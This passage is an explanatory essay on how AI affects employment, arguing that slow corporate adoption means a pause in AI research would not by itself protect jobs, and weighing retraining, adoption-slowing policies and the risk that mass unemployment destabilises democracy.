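Companies take up AI much more slowly than it improves. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey about a year earlier, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. This year, 14 percent said it had, and two thirds had seen little or no change. A PwC survey in August found that only 32 percent of US employees used AI often.

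Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that people had barely begun to learn what existing models can do. He thinks the economic effects would keep growing even if companies trained no new models for ten years. Irving wants governments to slow AI down, and he makes this point to reassure people that a pause would not end economic growth. His view also suggests that a pause would not protect jobs in the way some people hope.

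Suppose existing models could take over 20 percent of office work, and employers hand over 2 percent of all office work each year. Automation could then continue at that pace for ten years without any new model. If the next model came out a year late, office workers would notice no difference until the eleventh year.

Some pacing measures might even make job losses happen sooner. Larsen and Dean's cap would move much of a company's compute from research to serving customers, which would make existing models cheaper to use.

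This argument is weaker if better models also speed up adoption. They probably do to some extent, because companies have to reorganise less around an AI agent that rarely makes mistakes. Adoption could also accelerate suddenly. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment may rise gradually as AI improves, then jump when firms run entirely by machines become able to drive out firms that employ only people. Slower research would delay that jump and give people longer to prepare, but it wouldn't make the change gradual.

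*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 6 and 16 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, depending partly on how fast employers automate. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential, and a government could relax some of those requirements without slowing AI.

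Slowing adoption is the direct way to give workers more time. Besides a temporary tax, Beraja and Zorzi suggest reducing subsidies for automation or making firms pay more when they replace staff with machines. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would use some of the proceeds of AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

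### Hardship and catastrophe

Most of the harms in this evidence are serious but recoverable. People who lose their jobs to new technology earn less for the next decade, according to Goldman Sachs research reported by Whiteboard Advisors, and some never catch up. A country can still compensate them, retrain their children and rebuild their towns, which it could not do after an engineered pandemic or a takeover by AI.

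Job losses could contribute to a catastrophe if they made a country ungovernable. In *AI is plowing through the workplace*, Boak (2026) reports that Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, fears unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, has more than $500 million, or about $45 for each of the 11 million workers in Ramírez and colleagues' central estimate. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also be permanent.

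Nobody has measured how likely unemployment is to lead to either outcome. The China shock is a poor guide, because it displaced a small minority while most Americans gained slightly. In the worst of three scenarios that Anthropic published in September, one in five white-collar jobs disappears in four years, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). If workers left these jobs at the same rates as they leave routine jobs, about 17 percent would go over that time anyway, so employers could make most of the cuts without dismissing anyone. But employers would have to stop hiring for four years, and if other occupations were shrinking too, only about 8 percent of workers would leave, through retirement. The country would then have millions of unemployed office workers and a generation of graduates with nowhere to start their careers, while having to make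 its most important decisions about AI.
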